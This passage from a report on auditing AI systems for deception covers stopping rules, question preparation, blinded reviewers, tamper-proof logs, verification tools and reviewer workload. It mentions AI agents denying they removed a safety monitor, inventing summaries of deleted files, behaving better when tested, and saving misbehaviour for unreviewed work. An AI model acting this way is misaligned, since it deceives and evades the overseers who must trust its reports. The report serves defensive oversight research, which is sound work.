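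In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published a stopping rule that avoids this. The auditor starts with the odds that the system is deceptive and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, as in the earlier example of the agreeable assistant. The auditor stops when the odds reach a limit set in advance. For a 5% chance of error each way, the limit is 19 to 1 (0.95/0.05) for or against deception.

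Suppose the odds that a system is deceptive start even, and each suspicious sign is 1.5 times as likely from a deceptive system as from an honest one. Seven independent signs bring the odds to about 17 to 1, and an eighth raises them to about 26 to 1, which is past the limit.

A reply without a sign of deception is also evidence, because it makes honesty more likely. If a sign appears in 60% of a deceptive system's replies and 40% of an honest system's, each reply without it divides the odds of deception by 1.5. To keep the error rate to 5%, the auditor can stop once there are eight more replies of one kind than of the other, which takes 37 replies on average. A session of fixed length would need about 65 replies.

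These numbers hold only if the signs are independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, the earlier formula for correlated turns implies that 36 signs provide only as much evidence as eight independent ones. If the correlation is above 0.125, no number of signs from the same system is enough. An auditor who counts every stiff or evasive reply as independent evidence will stop too soon and be too confident.

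The likelihood ratios are also hard to know. Hedging words had a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in the festival game, but that figure may not apply to other models. The rule also depends on the starting odds. An auditor who believes that one system in twenty is deceptive starts at 19 to 1 against deception, so the rule would end the audit before the first question. If missing a deceptive system would be very harmful, the auditor should require much stronger evidence before clearing any system.

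Zhou and colleagues adapt Wald's idea to audits in which people choose each test case after seeing the last result. The auditor starts with one unit of money and, before each case, bets some of it that the system will do badly. If the system has no serious weakness, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and claim to have found a weakness as soon as the money reaches 20 units. In their experiments, this sometimes took only 20 observations.

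A system may pass an audit because the auditor was weak. Zhou and colleagues prove that passing shows general reliability only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any sizeable weakness, and even then only as the number of tests grows without limit.

A stopping rule also needs a cap on the number of queries. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested such rules on a simpler question, whether a service had secretly replaced the AI model its customers had asked for. When the service had replaced the model completely, one of the rules needed about 8 to 17 queries on average. In the hardest case, the same rule reached a verdict less than 1% of the time and otherwise ran to its limit of 200 queries. An auditor who reaches the cap without a verdict should record the case as undecided instead of guessing.

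The plan should also set a minimum length. In the 240-turn example, a system with the hidden behaviour acts honestly for its first 20 turns, so a stopping rule might clear it before the behaviour starts. These stopping rules have been tested directly in automated audits, but not with people judging whether an AI is deceiving them.

### Preparing questions and facts

The judge should arrive with facts that the system doesn't know the judge has. This advice is an inference from research on people, mainly the police trainees who learnt to withhold their evidence. Before a review, the judge could pick a few points where the log would contradict a false report, such as whether a test ran.

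The overseer can also set a test whose correct answer they already know. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests giving an agent a task it can't complete, such as summarising a deliberately deleted file. An honest agent would report that the file is missing, so an invented summary reveals dishonesty within a single turn. However, the test covers only one kind of dishonesty, and an agent that recognises the test may behave better than usual.

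An interviewer should prepare for the session but adapt the questions to the model's replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared prepared conversations with software that learnt from a model's replies which messages would make it fail. The prepared conversations found few or no failures in newer models, while the adaptive software succeeded in an average of 19% to 77% of attempts, depending on the task. This tested adaptive questioning directly, but the software needed a few thousand queries to learn, far more than a person could make in an interview. A person could still prepare the facts and the first few questions, then leave at least half of the session for following up.

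The wording of a question should not reveal what the judge hopes to hear. Experiments on sycophancy directly support this. For example, "Which tests failed?" is better than "The tests all passed, didn't they?"

### Who asks and who judges

The interview experiments and Turing tests suggested that taking part in a conversation can make people more trusting but also lets them follow up on answers. A planner could have one person question the system and a second, who has built up no rapport with it, read the record and send further questions. This arrangement is inferred from research on people, and nobody has compared it with a single judge for detecting deceptive AI.

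The two reviewers should each write down a verdict before seeing the other's. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) calculates that if each independently catches 70% of problems, together they would catch 91%. But real reviewers are rarely independent, and they may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking too.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second is a sensible precaution, but the evidence that it improves detection is mixed. Cymek had people search images for rare targets, either alone or as the first or second member of a pair. Second inspectors who couldn't see the first inspectors' marks showed no sign of reduced effort. Those who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching, but they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both cases, pairs found more targets than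 people working alone. In an earlier study of document checking, however, second readers who followed a highly reliable colleague missed more errors.

Neither judge should benefit if the system passes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this rule, although it is untested for AI oversight. It fits the earlier evidence that people are poor at noticing what they would rather not know. A manager whose project depends on the agent can explain what it was supposed to do, but someone else should decide whether it passes.

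### Comparing two systems

Putting two systems side by side removes the effect of a judge's general lean toward trust or suspicion, as long as exactly one of them is deceptive, as in a three-party Turing test. The imaginary judge with a d′ of 1.1 would be right about 71% of the time when judging one system without any lean, and about 78% of the time when choosing between two.

But the comparison takes two conversations. If turns were independent, the same judge could also reach 78% by spending twice as long with one system. Comparing two systems is better when turns from the same system are correlated, because the second system provides new evidence. The comparison also helps a judge who doesn't know how an honest system would answer.

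Studies have tested side-by-side comparison directly, with mixed results in the Turing tests and poor results in the festival game. In a real audit, both systems might be honest or both deceptive. Comparing a new model with the previous version would reveal a change in behaviour, but not an aim the two versions share. An opponent that argues against the system, as in debate, provides another kind of comparison and doesn't require a second system known to be honest.

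### Logs, outside records and verification tools

Overseers should check an agent's report against a record that the agent can't edit. Real incidents strongly support this, including one in which an agent denied having removed a safety monitor. But no experiment has measured how much more deception people catch with such a record than without one. For now, the recommendation is inferred from research on human lies, which people usually discover through outside evidence.

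People may not check an AI's answer even when they have a way to do so. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people ask an AI health assistant a question and receive a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The assistant was either very conversational or less conversational. Some people saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before they could continue, some could choose whether to click it, and the rest had no way to check.

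*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found a false answer more credible when the assistant was more conversational. A warning icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked to verify the answer, and nearly half of those given the option did. People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones or just more suspicious of everything. Each conversation had only one question, so the experiment also can't show whether people would keep clicking after an hour.

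In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right half of the time. They could check its answers against any other source, but some never did, while others always did. People who consulted more AI sources were more accurate overall, but those who visited more ordinary websites were not. The benefit of other AI sources was clear only when the chatbot was right, so a second AI may help people confirm a correct answer more than it helps them catch a wrong one. A friendlier chatbot also made people more likely to agree with its mistakes.

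This suggests that a session plan should require specific checks instead of leaving them to the judge. Each check should also lead to a source that can settle the question, such as the test output. Studies have directly tested required checks on false answers, but not on an AI that is trying to hide something.

Software that detects lies could also help, if judges use it well. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Half were lies. Each statement came with a verdict and a confidence level, which people believed came from a lie-detection model. The researchers had programmed the verdicts to be right either 89% or 54% of the time.

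The researchers measured separation with the AUC, another name for the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Accuracy of the model's verdicts | Model alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 54% | 0.54 | 0.57 |

People advised by the accurate model did much better than those advised by the poor one, but worse than if they had accepted its every verdict. They departed furthest from the model's advice when it was confident that a statement was a lie. Loconte and colleagues think this is partly because people overestimate their own ability and partly because accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

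A better rule than always accepting a detector's verdict is to decide in advance that every flag triggers a fixed check, however trustworthy the system seems. This rule is untested, but it would prevent a judge from dismissing a correct warning, and an honest system would not fail because of the flag alone. That protection matters because if only 5% of systems are deceptive, even a detector that is right 89% of the time about both honest and deceptive systems would flag more than two honest systems for every deceptive one.

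### Breaks and fresh reviewers

Fixed breaks may not always be needed to keep people attentive. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read the mammograms of more than a million women in real work, and found no decline in attention. The experts set their own pace and chose when to take breaks. By contrast, British rules for X-ray screening of air cargo normally allow no more than 20 minutes of continuous viewing, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images.

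When experts read 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours, the share of cancers they caught did not fall. Over the same stretch, the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. It rose again after a break. The experts' d′, which measures how well they could tell cancer from non-cancer, showed no clear change, so they had probably become more reluctant to raise an alarm rather than better at seeing cancer.

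A smaller Norwegian study did find a slight drop in detected cancers over a session. But in an airport study, screeners who could work for up to an hour and take breaks when they liked caught as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes.

Breaks may therefore matter less for reviewers who control their own pace than for people watching a stream they can't pause. Reading an agent's log is more like reading a mammogram, while supervising an agent live is more like watching Mackworth's clock. A planner could rotate live supervisors and let log readers choose their own breaks. Both suggestions are inferred from research on people. The two-hour figure may not apply to transcripts, because reading one can take far longer than the half-minute or so a typical mammogram takes.

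A fresh reviewer can also help in a way that a break can't, because they have no earlier judgement to defend. For a long audit, one option is to give someone who hasn't seen the rest of the record the last third, along with a short list of the system's instructions. That person will miss contradictions with earlier statements, so the first reviewer should still read the whole record.

### How much each reviewer can handle

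Official guidance from the EU and Britain says that reviewers need enough time but sets no standard number of minutes or cases. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) recommends sufficient time for review, protection from overload, and training on examples of the system's failures. It also suggests having reviewers make their own decision before they see the system's. *Human review*, from the British regulator ICO, asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload and to log each time they overrule the AI.

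EDPS uses Australia's Robodebt scheme to show what can happen when an organisation rewards speed. From 2016 to 2019, an automated system sent debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but many approved them without a proper check because management's targets favoured volume. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews suggest that AI users under time pressure similarly put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced the result.

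Systems that seem equally good can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 1,000 tasks a week and ten minutes per review, that is about 65 hours of review a week for the first system and 49 for the second.

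The same paper cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short stretches keep each review small but require more reviews, which can lead to approval fatigue. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this fatigue can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

An overseer who can't read everything closely has to choose between skimming it all and reading a sample closely. Suppose one reviewer has six hours for 200 reports. That allows under two minutes for each report, or 18 minutes for each of a random 20. The sample will catch more problems only if close reading is more than ten times as likely to find one as skimming. That may well be true for omissions that only the log reveals. The sample must be random and secret, as in an interactive proof, or an agent could save its misbehaviour for work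 that nobody will read. The overseer should review serious actions, such as turning off a monitor, every time. Both rules are untested for AI agents.

Planners can find out whether their reviewers have too much to do by planting known problems in the work. Airports already add fake weapons to X-ray images, and the ICO and Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar tests for people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues would also track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Planted problems are well established in other jobs but untested as a way to improve AI oversight. A small number gives only a rough estimate, because a reviewer who catches seven out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The planted problems must also resemble the deception the planner is worried about. A reviewer who spots every planted coding error may still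 not notice when an accurate report leaves out a crucial fact.
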